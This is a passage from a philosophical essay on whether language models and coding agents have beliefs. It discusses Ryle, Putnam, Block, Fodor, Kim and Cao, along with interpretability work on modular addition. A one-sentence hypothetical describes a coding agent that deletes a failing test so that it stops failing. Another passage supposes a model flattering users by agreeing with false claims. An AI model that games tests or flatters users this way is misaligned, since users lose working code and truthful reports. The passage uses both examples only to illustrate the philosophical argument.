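The coding agent, like the model that was given a prompt, got its information from text in its input. But the prompts in the experiment mostly contradicted what the model had learned in training, while nothing in the agent's training contradicts the error message, so the agent's belief may not be as shallow as the model's. The experiment is a reason to challenge the agent before we credit it with a belief, but it doesn't give us reason to expect the agent to change its answer when challenged.

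### Does instability rule out belief?

Critics can still object that a believer needs a settled view, and that a model's view seems to depend on who is asking and how. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard this as the crucial question, and ask whether a chatbot's output is stable enough to be best explained as the pursuit of goals. They think how language models behave in games suggests that it may be, but they don't find the evidence decisive.

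One reply is that each conversation involves a separate believer. A model that prefers waffles in one conversation and eggs in another is then no more inconsistent than two people with different tastes. This reply fits the coding agent, whose belief depends on an error message that other conversations don't contain. It also gets some support from Smolin and Wilder, who let models reason about a case for a while, ran separate continuations from the same point, and compared the beliefs they inferred from each. The inferred beliefs changed meaningfully as the reasoning went on, so Smolin and Wilder think it is sometimes useful to distinguish what one run of a model believes from what the underlying model believes.

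However, this reply can't explain reversals within a conversation, such as Claude's answer about manganese. It can also make belief trivial. A disposition includes what a system *would* do if someone asked differently. If every rewording creates a new believer, each believer answers one question once, and no pattern remains. We need a reason to count two believers besides their different answers, for example that the two conversations contain different information.

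Another reply is that a stable goal lies behind the varying answers. A model that aims to please might tell one user that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and agree with another who keeps insisting that it's Barcelona. Human flatterers do the same, and we don't conclude that they have no beliefs. But if the model is doing this, we can't learn what it believes about Spain from its answers and need some other way to find out. We also have to be able to predict something new from the goal, for instance that the model will go back to Madrid as soon as a different user asks. And an aim to please doesn't explain why Claude called iron element 27, since no user wanted that answer.

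A third possibility is that a model has a stable belief and expresses it badly. Smolin and Wilder found some signs of this in weaker models. Their answers conflicted when the framing of a decision changed, but sometimes still followed a single underlying number, as if the model were converting it to a different scale each time. People are also inconsistent when they convert vague convictions into percentages and bets. This explanation works only where the errors are regular enough to predict.

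These replies succeed in some cases and fail in others, so it makes little sense to ask whether language models in general are stable enough to have beliefs. In Schwitzgebel's sense, a current model may well believe* that Paris is the capital of France but have no belief* about whether waffles are better than eggs.

### Is dispositionalism bad science?

The philosophers Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum reject the dispositional approach in "Against Dispositionalism" (2018). According to Schwitzgebel, they object that a properly scientific account of belief would look for the cognitive architecture that underlies it and define belief in those terms.

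Dispositions can seem to explain very little. If believing that the ice is thin just *is* a tendency to keep to the edge, give warnings and so on, it seems empty to say that a skater keeps to the edge because he believes it. Ryle accepted that such explanations don't give causes. In *Ryle's Behaviorism*, Place (1999) traces this to Ryle's assumption that a cause must be an event just before its effect, like a stone hitting a window. The glass was brittle all along, so Ryle counted its brittleness as a reason why the window broke and not as a cause. Schwitzgebel replies that "the glass broke because it was fragile" is still a good explanation. Given that explanation, for example, we needn't look for an unusually heavy stone.

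His main answer is that the study of human cognitive architecture covers only human beings, or perhaps mammals. If we define belief by what that science discovers, we rule out aliens and machines as believers before we have examined them. He imagines two friends, Trina and Jordan, who think, feel and behave alike, although Jordan has a very different internal architecture. If we said that Trina *believes* plaid dungarees are hideous and that Jordan only *schmelieves* it, we would soon want a word for what they have in common, because that is what we care about when we choose their birthday presents.

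This is a strong argument against defining belief by the details of the human brain, but a weaker one against Fodor, whose inner sentences could exist in many different materials. He could say that Trina and Jordan behave alike because both have such sentences. Schwitzgebel's account also doesn't explain why the dispositions that make up a belief occur together, or when some will occur without the others. To predict whether the model with the false law of gravity will rely on it in a new task, researchers may have to find out how the network stores it. Schwitzgebel can accept that research while denying that what it finds inside the network is the belief itself.

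Interpretability research also depends on behaviour. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that current methods of matching a model's internal states to beliefs and desires are too fragile to rely on. To label a network state as the belief that cakes bake at 450°F, researchers first need an idea of what a system with that belief would do, such as set a smart oven too high.

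## What did Putnam mean by a functional state, and could a language model be in one?

Putnam agreed that we judge what other creatures feel and think mainly by their behavior, but he argued that their mental states are not dispositions to behave.

### Pain that nobody shows

Putnam imagined a community of "super-spartans" in *Brains and Behaviour*, a talk he gave in 1961. The adults have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain. They don't wince, scream or grit their teeth, and if they mention a pain at all, they do so in a pleasant voice. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but think it is important not to show it.

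A behaviourist could reply that the super-spartans' children still cry, so the species has normal pain responses. Putnam therefore supposed that, after millions of years, the children are born speaking the language and sharing the adults' ideals. He then imagined "super-super-spartans", who won't even admit to feeling pain and who pretend not to know the word. One may think that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and then think that screaming would disgrace his family.

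Putnam concluded that pain normally causes wincing and groaning but doesn't consist in them. He compared pain with polio. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms, but after the virus was discovered, they said that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease. A cause can also occur without its usual effects, so someone could be in pain without wincing or groaning.

A behaviourist may object that nobody could distinguish super-super-spartans from people who feel nothing. Putnam replied that we could examine their brains. Suppose human brains gave off waves that a simple scheme decoded into English, and the decoded sentences matched what people were thinking. If the same scheme turned a super-super-spartan's waves into complaints about pain, we would have good evidence that he was in pain.

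Putnam's super-super-spartan story is less effective against Ryle, who included feelings and imaginings in the pattern of dispositions. A super-super-spartan in pain is still disposed to think "this is unbearable". But if the pattern includes thoughts, we can't explain what thoughts and feelings are in terms of behaviour alone.

### What a belief makes someone do

Belief raises the same difficulty. Ryle's skater keeps to the edge because he both believes the ice is thin and doesn't want to fall in. If he had bet a friend that he would get wet, the same belief would lead him to skate to the middle.

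Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach objected in the 1950s that a behaviourist can't define beliefs or desires in terms of behaviour without circularity, because what a desire makes someone do depends on her beliefs, and what a belief makes her do depends on her desires. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, illustrates this with someone who wants an ice cream cone. She will take the one in front of her only if she knows what it is and doesn't suspect that it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke. She may also refuse it because she doesn't want to owe anyone a favour. Even the word for the behaviour may presuppose a mental state. In an example from a reading for the MIT course *24.09x Minds and Machines*, the same movements could be a throw or a dance to get ants off.

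Suppose two coding agents both believe that the function parse_date is missing. One wants the code to work, so it writes the function. The other wants only to stop a test from failing, so it deletes the test. If we identified the belief only by looking for an agent that writes the function, we would wrongly conclude that the second agent lacked it.

Functionalists accept that beliefs and desires depend on each other, so they define the two together. Functionalism also requires more than behaviourism in one respect, since a system could respond correctly to every input and still lack the right internal states.

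### A machine that looks up its replies

People can pretend to be in pain, so pain behaviour isn't enough for pain. But Block noticed that this kind of example doesn't work for intelligence. He used the word to mean the ability to think or reason at all, and something without that ability couldn't pretend perfectly to have it.

Block was arguing against a definition of intelligence based on Alan Turing's 1950 test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The definition counts a system as intelligent if it is disposed to reply sensibly to whatever anyone might type. Block imagined a machine with that disposition but no intelligence. Its programmers have written out and stored every sensible conversation of a certain length. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything typed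 so far and types the next line.

The machine only searches a list, although its programmers had to think to write it. Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it, though he didn't require that processing to resemble ours. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. But Block stipulated that the machine answers as an intelligent person would, so a critic has to explain what in its behaviour shows this.

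Some people suspect that language models work like Block's machine. We can check this with a calculation. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible strings of 100 tokens, about the length of a short paragraph, is

50,000¹⁰⁰ = (5 × 10⁴)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Most of the 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token strings are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each point, 10¹⁰⁰ strings would remain. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a training text of ten trillion tokens contains at most about 10¹³ different strings of that length. So no trained model can be a table with a separate entry for every input. It must use some procedure that handles many inputs in similar ways.

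The calculation doesn't show that a model has memorised little. The model may have stored many passages word for word, and it may answer an exam question correctly because the question and its answer were in the training text. The calculation also doesn't show that the model's procedure is intelligent. The chatbot ELIZA doesn't store whole conversations either. It picks out key words and inserts them into stock replies. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind when they think of their father. A version of about 200 lines of code can reply to any input.

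Nobody could build Block's machine, but it is still a problem for the definition he was attacking, that being intelligent is having the right disposition. By that definition, the machine would be intelligent if it existed.

### A vending machine with two states

Putnam needed a way to describe inner states without saying what they are made of, and he found one in the machine table, an idea from the theory of computing. A machine table lists a system's possible states and inputs, and gives the system's output and next state for each combination. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block gives the example of a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

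| Input | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a Coke, goes to S1 |
| Dime | Gives a Coke, stays in S1 | Gives a Coke and a nickel, goes to S1 |

The machine starts in S1. If a customer puts in a dime, she gets a Coke and the machine stays in S1. If she puts in a nickel, she gets nothing yet, but the machine moves to S2. A second nickel then gets her a Coke, while a dime gets her a Coke and a nickel in change. Either coin returns the machine to S1.

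We can't predict what a dime will do unless we know which state the machine is in. But the table describes S1 and S2 only by how they relate to coins, Cokes and each other. A lever could be up in S1 and down in S2, or a chip could store a 0 in S1 and a 1 in S2. The table also covers what the machine *would* do. If nobody ever puts in a dime when the machine is in S2, the table still describes the machine correctly as long as it would have given a nickel back.

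Functionalists claim that our own mental states are defined in the same way as S1 and S2, but in a vastly larger table. A crude functionalist might call S1 "wanting a dime" and S2 "wanting a nickel", but, as Block says, no functionalist thinks that a Coke machine wants anything.

Putnam used a more general device, the probabilistic automaton, whose table gives probabilities. Suppose an old Coke machine swallows one dime in twenty when it is in S1. Its table would then include

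P(Coke | S1, dime) = 0.95
P(nothing | S1, dime) = 0.05

The original machine is the special case where every probability is 0 or 1. For an organism, Putnam took the inputs to come from its senses and the outputs to go to its muscles or other motor organs.

### Putnam's hypothesis about pain

Putnam used "Description", with a capital D, for any true statement that a system has states related as some machine table specifies. One system can have many Descriptions, because we can divide up its states in different ways. In 1967 Putnam proposed that

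1. every organism that can feel pain is a probabilistic automaton;
2. every such organism has at least one Description of a certain kind, so that the ability to feel pain consists in having a suitable functional organisation;
3. no such organism has a decomposition into parts that each have a Description of that kind;
4. for each Description of that kind, certain sensory inputs are pain inputs, and an organism that fits the Description is in pain if and only if it is receiving at least one of them.

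Putnam admitted that this was vague, mainly because he couldn't yet specify the "certain kind" of Description. He suggested that the organism must have something like a preference ranking, a way to learn from experience, and sensors that normally signal damage to its body, and that it would rank those signals very low. He added the condition about parts so that a swarm of bees wouldn't count as one creature in pain. A coding agent has no sensors for damage to itself, so on these suggestions it isn't in pain, even if it writes that it is.

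Putnam presented this as an empirical hypothesis, like the discovery that temperature is mean molecular kinetic energy, and not as an account of what the word "pain" means. In its favour, he pointed out that we recognise states such as thirst in other species by how they behave. We wouldn't call an animal thirsty unless it seemed to seek drink and to stop once it had drunk enough. Similar behaviour is some reason to expect a similar functional organisation, but much less reason to expect similar physical details, as with the octopus. He also allowed that a body and a soul together could have the right organisation, if souls exist.

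This hypothesis defines pains by current inputs, but beliefs can't be defined that way because they usually outlast the inputs that caused them. In *The mental life of some machines*, a 1962 lecture reprinted later, Putnam (1975) used the comparison with machines to explain preferring and believing as well as feeling. He held that to say a creature prefers A to B is to make a claim about its functional organisation. To predict what the creature will do, we also need to know what else it prefers and believes.

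### Why a belief can't be one state in the table

The simplest way to extend the hypothesis to the whole mind is to identify each type of mental state with one state in the machine table, as S1 is one state of the Coke machine. In *What Psychological States are Not*, Block and Fodor (1972) argued that this can't work.

One reason is that a probabilistic automaton is in only one state at a time, while a person can at once have a headache, think about lunch and believe that Paris is in France. Block and Fodor suggested that the best model of a person might be several automata running in parallel and communicating with one another. A single automaton could do the same job, but its states would no longer match individual beliefs. To keep track of 30 independent beliefs, each of which it might have or lack, it would need 2³⁰ states, or about a billion, and each belief would correspond to about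 half a billion of those states.

Block and Fodor also pointed out that there is no limit to the number of things a person could believe. She could believe that 1 + 1 = 2, that 2 + 2 = 4, and so on. Her memory and lifespan limit how far she gets, but her understanding of arithmetic does not. A machine table is a finite list of states, so it can't have one for each possible belief. A list also leaves out how beliefs are related. Believing that it is cold and wet is clearly related to believing that it is cold, but two entries in a list needn't have anything in common. They thought that beliefs, like sentences, must be built from parts by rules.

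Another objection is that machine tables distinguish states too finely. If you are likely to say "damn" when you stub your toe and I am likely to say "darn", our pains would count as different types of state. A difference in one state can also make other states differ. If a second vending machine differs from the first only in giving a Pepsi and a nickel when it receives a dime in S2, its S2 is a different state from the first machine's S2. A nickel in S1 leads to S2, so the two S1 states differ as well, and the machines have no states in common. By this standard, two people who differed in one reaction might share no mental states. The same might be true of two versions of a language model that gave slightly different probabilities to one word.

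Block and Fodor thought these objections were fairly decisive against the one-to-one version but didn't refute every kind of functionalism. A mental state might still correspond to what they called a computational state, meaning any state we can define in terms of a machine's inputs, outputs and table states. "Has just proved Fermat's last theorem" describes such a state, and so would "is in one of the half-billion states that include this belief". This makes functionalism more plausible but less informative, because we now have to say which computational state a belief is.

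### A nation that runs one mind

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block also argued that something could have our whole functional organisation and still lack a mind. He imagined an artificial body that sends its sensory signals by radio to the people of China, whom he chose because they numbered about a billion. Satellites display a letter for the system's current state, and each person has one small task. For example, when the letter is G and input 17 arrives, one person sends output 191 to the body and changes the letter to M. Together they carry out a machine table that describes you, so for an hour the nation and the body do what you would do, and for the same functional reasons.

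According to the machine-table version of functionalism, this system has your mental states for that hour. Block thought we should doubt this, especially for sensations. If you have a headache, for example, the theory implies that the nation has one too. The system's slowness doesn't show that it lacks mental states, since we can imagine intelligent creatures so slow that we would notice their conversations only in time-lapse films.

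Putnam could appeal to his condition about parts, because the nation consists largely of people who can feel pain themselves. Block replied by imagining a remote part of the universe where tiny creatures fly spaceships the size of our elementary particles. The ships behave so much like those particles that together they form something just like oxygen and carbon. You settle there and eat the local food, and after a few years your body consists mostly of these ships and their crews. Block thought that you would still think and feel as before. If he is right, a system can have a mind even when its parts have minds of their own.

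The example is weaker against functionalism about belief. Block himself said that beliefs seem to depend on functional organisation in a way that sensations don't. He thought it hard to see how two people could be functionally alike if one believed p and not q, and the other believed q and not p. He also described a version in which the little workers copy human psychological processes, not just reactions. If psychologists found that remembering something means storing a sentence-like object, and one of the workers had stored that object, we would have reason to say that the system remembered it.

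Block also argued that the nation's screams are poor evidence of pain, because its organisers designed it to imitate a person and that design best explains the screams. Grzankowski and colleagues reason similarly about language models trained on human descriptions of experience.

### The states of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that are good at tracking how the words in a text depend on one another. We can write a machine table for one by treating the whole text so far, t₁, …, tₙ, as its state. When a user or a tool supplies an input token u, the system produces no output, and its new state is the old text with u added. When the model outputs a token t, which it does with probability P(t | t₁, …, tₙ), determined by the weights, t is added to the text in the same way. The number of states is finite because a model can take in only a limited length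 of text.

So a language model is a probabilistic automaton, but this is almost uninformative because, as Putnam noted, everything is one under some Description. If we count nothing that happens to a stone as a change of state, the stone is what he called a "null" machine, which has only one state. Someone who has died also fits a machine table, because her inputs and outputs now form a finite list that some machine could reproduce. To argue that a language model has beliefs, we have to show that it has the right kind of organisation.

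The table above can't show this, because Block's lookup machine could have the same table. The machine's state is also the conversation so far, and with suitable stored replies it could give each output with the same probability. Nobody could store the whole table, because it would have about as many entries as there are possible texts, but the model only has to work out the entry it needs. If we treat the text as the state, we record only what went in and came out, which brings us back to behaviourism. We have to look at what happens between the text and the reply to find a difference between the two systems.

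In a transformer, this means looking at the activations. The weights and the text determine them, so they don't add any new overall states, but we can use them to study what different overall states have in common. Thousands of differently worded texts might show that parse_date is missing. Suppose they all produced the same feature in the activations, and this feature led the model to report the problem, avoid calling the function, and write it when asked to repair the code. The feature would then be a good candidate for the functional state of believing that the function is missing. It would be a computational state in Block and Fodor's sense, and the model could have many such features at once. Block's machine would have no counterpart, because each of its stored replies is independent of the others. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has such a feature.

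We also have to decide where the system ends. A model's own output is text, but the output of the whole agent includes the commands that change the programmer's files, and a note the agent has saved for later might count as part of its state. Block held that whoever describes a system may choose what to count as its inputs and outputs, but he showed that the choice can be too loose or too strict. If anything can count, a rich man could arrange the finances of Bolivia so that debits, credits and growth rates were related just as his own inputs, outputs and mental states are. Bolivia's economy would then count as having a mind, which Block was certain it couldn't have. But if inputs must be light and sound and outputs must be movements of arms and legs, we exclude creatures with different bodies for no good reason. Block imagined someone so badly burned that she can communicate only by varying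 her brain waves in Morse code. She can still have beliefs, so it would be arbitrary to dismiss a language model just because it communicates in text.

### Everyday platitudes or human psychology?

Functionalists agree that belief is a role but disagree about how to find out what that role is. Common-sense functionalists take it from what everybody knows about the mind. The philosopher David Lewis, whom Block quotes, restricted the description to "platitudes which are common knowledge among us", such as the platitude that pain tends to make people worry. Psychofunctionalists take the role from scientific psychology, which may include facts that most people have never heard of.

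Both can use a method that Lewis adapted from Frank Ramsey to avoid the circle of beliefs and desires. We write down everything our theory says about mental states, replace each mental term with a variable, and say that some set of states fits the whole description. For the coding agent, a very short theory would give us this:

*There are states F and G such that an error message about an undefined function causes F, the words "fix this test" cause G, F and G together cause the system to write the function, and this system is in F.*

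F takes the place of the belief and G of the desire, and neither word appears. In general, if T is the theory and F₁ is the variable for the state we want to define, then

x is in that state ↔ ∃F₁ … ∃Fₙ [T(F₁, …, Fₙ; inputs; outputs) and x has F₁]

The symbol ∃ means "there is", and ↔ means "if and only if".

The coding agent fits the short theory, but so does a simple script that detects the word "undefined" and inserts a standard function. Block made the same point with a device that has artificial skin, a brow that wrinkles and a recording of "ouch". Common sense includes many more platitudes than the short theory does. Someone who believes that a function is missing will usually stop believing it when she finds the function, will draw conclusions about other programs that need it, and will act differently if she wants something different. The script doesn't satisfy most of these platitudes,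 and we have to test the agent to find out whether it does.

Common sense may also be mistaken, so Lewis required only that *most* of the platitudes hold. In other cases, there may be no platitude to apply. Block's example was surgeons who remove people's brains for cleaning while the brains stay connected to their bodies by radio. There is likewise no settled common-sense view about whether a thousand runs of the same model share a belief.

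Psychofunctionalists can use better theories, but these describe human beings. Block imagined Martians who trade with us, enjoy our films and write for our philosophy journals. Psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. For example, Martians might rely on extra calculation where we rely on large memories, or reason from few axioms and many rules where we use many axioms and few rules. If having beliefs requires human psychology, the Martians have none. Block called that conclusion crude chauvinism. His example supports the same conclusion as Schwitzgebel's example of Trina and Jordan.

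A possible solution is a universal psychology that covers every creature with a mind. Block thought this might work, but we would have to decide which creatures to study before we had the theory. We don't yet have such a psychology to apply to language models, and whether it should cover them is part of the dispute.

### Do language agents fit the role?

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) surveys what these theories imply for language agents, which are systems that add memory and planning to a language model. Its main example is a group of agents that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023 to live in Smallville, a simulated town. Each agent begins with a written backstory and goals. A program records the agent's observations as English sentences in a "memory stream", picks out the important and relevant ones, and gives them to a language model, which writes a plan for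 the day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents and asked them what they would like to do there.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reach different verdicts on different versions of functionalism:

| Version | Where the role comes from | Do language agents have beliefs and desires? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispositions to behave and think, without consciousness | The pattern of dispositions | Yes |
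| Putnam's | States of a machine table | Possibly |
| Lewis's | Everyday platitudes | It seems so |
| Psychofunctionalism | Human psychology | Perhaps not |

They are right that the answer depends on the version of functionalism. Putnam's own version gives no definite answer until someone specifies what kind of machine table belief requires, and Block and Fodor's objections to it apply even when it is used to describe human beings.

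Their most interesting argument, from Lewis's version, is that the sentences in such an agent's memory are *designed* to work as the platitudes about belief and desire describe. But a designer can label a file "beliefs" without giving its contents the role of beliefs. To test whether the sentence "The party starts at five" has that role, we could change "five" to "seven" and see whether the agent rewrites its invitations and arrives later. We could also check what happens when the agent is told that the party is cancelled. The program adds new observations to the memory stream, so the old sentence may remain alongside the news. The agent will then behave like someone who has changed her mind only if the program retrieves the news rather than the old sentence, or the language model detects the conflict.

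The memory stream may also leave out much of what guides the agent. When the agent plans a party, it relies on information about parties that the language model learned in training but that isn't in the stream. If the agent has beliefs about what guests usually enjoy, they depend on states of the network, and we can't read them in the stream. Even the sentences in the stream affect the plan only because the network processes them, so we still need to know how it does this.

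Block proposed that if our *only* reason to think a system has a mind is that someone built it to match our functional organisation, then differences in how it works inside are reasons to doubt that it has one. The Smallville agents nearly fit this description because their designers copied the everyday picture of observing, remembering and planning. The principle is a reason for caution but doesn't show that the agents lack beliefs, and Block himself denied that a believer must work as we do. *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing* (2025), a reply to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, goes further, arguing that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents cast doubt on whether they have beliefs.

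The agents in the example are also several years old and used GPT-3.5, which OpenAI has long since replaced. A better model might handle conflicting memories more sensibly, and newer agents may not store their information in the same way. Our coding agent has no file of sentences labelled as beliefs. The nearest thing is the error message in its accumulated text, which remains there after the agent writes the function. If the message were the belief, the agent would still believe the function was missing after writing it. More plausibly, the belief is a state that the message produces at first, and that the agent no longer enters once the text also shows that the function exists.

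## Does it matter that a neural network is not a brain?

The coding agent runs on computer chips, so the state that the error message produces in it is physically very different from anything in a programmer's head. Putnam's best-known argument suggests that this difference alone doesn't rule out belief.

### Putnam's octopus

Putnam aimed the argument at the identity theory. To say what pain is, an identity theorist has to find a physical and chemical state of the brain that occurs in every creature in pain, including mammals, reptiles and octopuses. It must also be a state that can't occur in any creature unable to feel pain. The theory covers every mental state, so one counterexample would refute it, and Putnam expected hunger to provide one:

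1. If hunger is a particular physical-chemical state of the brain, then every hungry creature has a brain in that state.
2. Mammals and octopuses both get hungry.
3. The physical-chemical state that goes with hunger is almost certainly different in mammals and octopuses.
4. So hunger is almost certainly not a particular physical-chemical state of the brain.

Premise 3 is a claim about biology that could be wrong, and Putnam gave a reason for caution. The eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved separately, from different kinds of cell, but have nearly the same structure. Evolution might likewise produce the same brain state for pain everywhere, though Putnam thought this an ambitious hypothesis. An identity theorist could also call "the mammal state or the octopus state" a single state, but Putnam dismissed this move as ad hoc.

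Even if the argument works, its conclusion is only negative. Octopuses have neurons too, so the argument doesn't show by itself that anything could be hungry, or believe something, without neurons. To show that, we also need functionalism. If what hungry mammals and octopuses share is a functional organisation, then something without neurons might have it too.

### Fodor on money

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to every science above physics, including economics and psychology. Many philosophers expected these sciences to reduce to physics. Millikan, in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, gives an example of a successful reduction. Cooks know that baking soda bubbles when they mix it with something sour. Chemists can explain this by identifying baking soda with sodium bicarbonate, sourness with hydrogen ions, and the gas in the bubbles with carbon dioxide.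 Each of the cooks' terms corresponds to one of the chemists' terms.

Fodor doubted that economists' terms correspond to physicists' terms in this way. His example was Gresham's law, which says that "bad money drives out good" because people spend debased coins and hoard sound ones. Every payment is a physical event, but the interesting things that payments have in common are not physical. Some people pay with strings of wampum (shell beads), some with dollar bills and some by signing a cheque. A physical description of all payments would be a long list of unrelated items joined by "or", and it would have to include every form of money that people *could* use.

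Fodor accepted what he called token physicalism, the view that each individual event is a physical event. He rejected type physicalism, the view that every kind of thing a science mentions is a physical kind. On his view, each person's belief that it is raining might be some event in her brain, even if those events have no neurological property in common. He thought computers made a shared neurological property less likely, because if some machines fit psychological descriptions, no description in terms of neurons could cover both them and us. But this argument assumes that a machine can fit a psychological description, so we can't use it to prove that one does.

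### Is belief like jade?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim drew an opposing conclusion from the same premise in "Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction" (1992). The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose a geologist tests hundreds of pieces of jade, finds that they all share some property, and then learns that every piece was jadeite. Her results give her no reason to expect the same of nephrite, so she hasn't discovered a law about jade. Kim argued that if human and octopus pains are as physically different as functionalists think, there are no laws about pain in general either. Psychologists would need one theory for humans and another for octopuses.

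Fodor himself had denied that joining two laws with "or" makes another law. Sunlight causes green plants to make carbohydrates, and friction causes heat, but it isn't a law that sunlight on plants *or* friction causes carbohydrates *or* heat. Kim could say that "pain" also disguises an "or". In 1997 Fodor replied that philosophers can't settle this, since "only God gets to decide whether there are laws about pains". Loewer quotes him in *Why is there Anything Except Physics* and finds this immensely implausible as a claim about how the world is structured.

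Fodor's own example of money suggests a less mysterious reply. Wampum and dollar bills are physically less alike than jadeite and nephrite, but economists can still generalise about money because people use all of it in the same way. Similarly, there could be general truths about beliefs if evolution and training both tend to produce states that do the same job.

Kim's argument is still a useful warning about AI. For example, if people defend an opinion more stubbornly after arguing for it in public, we can't assume that language models do too. We would have to test the models separately, even if we were sure that they had opinions.

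### How finely should we compare?

William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected in "Multiple Realizability Revisited" (1999) that Putnam's argument applies a double standard by describing pain loosely and brains in detail. As Cao (2022) explains in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, they thought that if we described both loosely, human and octopus brains would have as much in common as human and octopus pains. If we described both in detail, the pains would differ as well as the brains. Either way, we wouldn't find one mental state with two different physical bases.

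This is a fair objection to the octopus example, but it doesn't help someone who thinks that only brains can have beliefs. A description loose enough to cover both human and octopus brains might be "many connected units that pass signals to one another and adjust their connections with experience". Many artificial neural networks fit that too. Anyone who adds that the units must be living cells needs a reason to think this matters for belief.

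Lawrence Shapiro asked in 2000 what counts as a real difference between two realisations. *Functional kinds in the special sciences* illustrates his dilemma with two corkscrews, a winged one and a waiter's model. If two corkscrews differ only in properties that don't help them remove corks, such as colour, they aren't two ways of being a corkscrew. If they work by different mechanisms, Shapiro thought, we can say little about both except that they remove corks, which we knew already. Shapiro and Thomas Polger later argued that real cases of multiple realisation are much rarer than philosophers assume.

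Things that do the same job by different mechanisms can have other things in common too. Any corkscrew, whatever its mechanism, has to grip the cork and let a person of ordinary strength pull it out. Likewise, anything that acts on stored information about a changing world needs a way to replace whatever is out of date, and we can study how well different systems do this.

Shapiro's test also helps identify which physical differences matter. If engineers move a language model to another manufacturer's chips and it carries out the same computation, the change is like repainting a corkscrew. The differences between a transformer and a brain may be more like those between the two corkscrews' mechanisms.

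### Could a machine believe, and does this one?

Putnam's argument, combined with functionalism, supports the claim that something without a brain could have beliefs. It doesn't show that a particular neural network has them, though people often confuse the two claims. Similarly, knowing that corkscrews can be made from many materials doesn't tell us whether the metal object in the kitchen drawer is a corkscrew.

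Critics of AI can make the opposite mistake. If a language model gives up its opinions too easily to count as a believer, that is not evidence that believers need brains, because a better model on the same chips might not give them up so easily.

Goldstein and Levinstein take conditions from several theories of representation, such as that a system's internal states carry information about the world and affect its behaviour, and look for experimental evidence that existing language models meet each one. They conclude that language models do represent the world, but they don't think this is enough for belief.

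### Could only living tissue do the job?

Cao agrees with functionalists that mental states depend on what a system's parts do, but thinks Putnam's bet that minds could be made from very different materials was much less safe than it looked, because what a part has to do limits what it can be made from. For instance, the brain's colour plays no role in thinking, but Cao doubts that any collection of green materials could do everything a brain does.

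Zenon Pylyshyn and others imagined replacing someone's neurons one by one with chips that respond to each input exactly as the neurons did. The person would supposedly go on talking as before. Building such chips would be difficult because neurons do much more than exchange electrical pulses. Nitric oxide, a gas, diffuses through brain tissue and affects how neurons behave. ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between them. Astrocytes, cells that aren't neurons, directly control some fruit fly behaviour. A replacement part would have to produce and respond to all of this at the right speed. Simulating even one interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond takes a huge amount of computation.

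Cao is writing about functional organisation and not specifically about consciousness, so her argument bears on belief too. Whether it counts against a coding agent having beliefs depends on how much of what the brain does is part of the role of belief. She doubts that another material could reproduce the mind as a whole, but is agnostic or even optimistic about narrow abilities, and mentions artificial networks that reproduce some of them. Belief seems to lie somewhere between a narrow ability and the whole mind. If a woman believes that her house is on fire, her heart beats faster and she may not sleep that night. If these effects are part of the belief's role, no coding agent has a belief of that kind. But if the role is only to respond to evidence, support inferences and guide action, nitric oxide may just be part of how human brains fill it. The everyday platitudes about belief that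 Lewis relied on favour this narrower role, and none of them is about chemistry.

Cao also points out that an answer is the same whether someone speaks it or a screen displays it, but that it is a mistake to conclude from this that very different processes could count as the same thinking. Block's machine, which looks up its replies, is an extreme example of such a different process.

John Searle took a stronger position in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980). He argued that running a program is never enough for understanding, or for any state that is about something, so his view covers belief as well as consciousness. He compared such states to lactation and photosynthesis, since nobody expects a computer simulation of either to produce milk or sugar. He allowed that something without neurons could think if it had the same causal powers as the brain, but he never explained which powers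 it would need. His comparison is also open to question, because belief may be more like calculation than lactation, and a simulated calculator gives real answers.

In "Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism" (2025), the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, and in particular on how brains regulate bodies that have to keep themselves going. He distinguishes consciousness from intelligence, so someone could accept his view and still think that the coding agent has beliefs, unless, like Schwitzgebel, they counted conscious experiences among the dispositions that make up a full belief.

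### Two ways to add on a clock

Researchers can examine an artificial network much more closely than a brain, so they can look for cases where two networks do the same job differently. The best-studied example is modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock. A three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. By examining the networks' weights and activations, they found that the networks had learned to add numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, reported that small changes to a network's design could lead it to learn a different method. Their networks added numbers on a circle of 59, but an ordinary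 12-hour clock is enough to explain both methods.

In the "Clock" method, the network treats each number as an angle. Each hour is 30°, so 10 is 300° and 3 is 90°. They add up to 390°, which is one full turn plus 30°, so the answer is 1.

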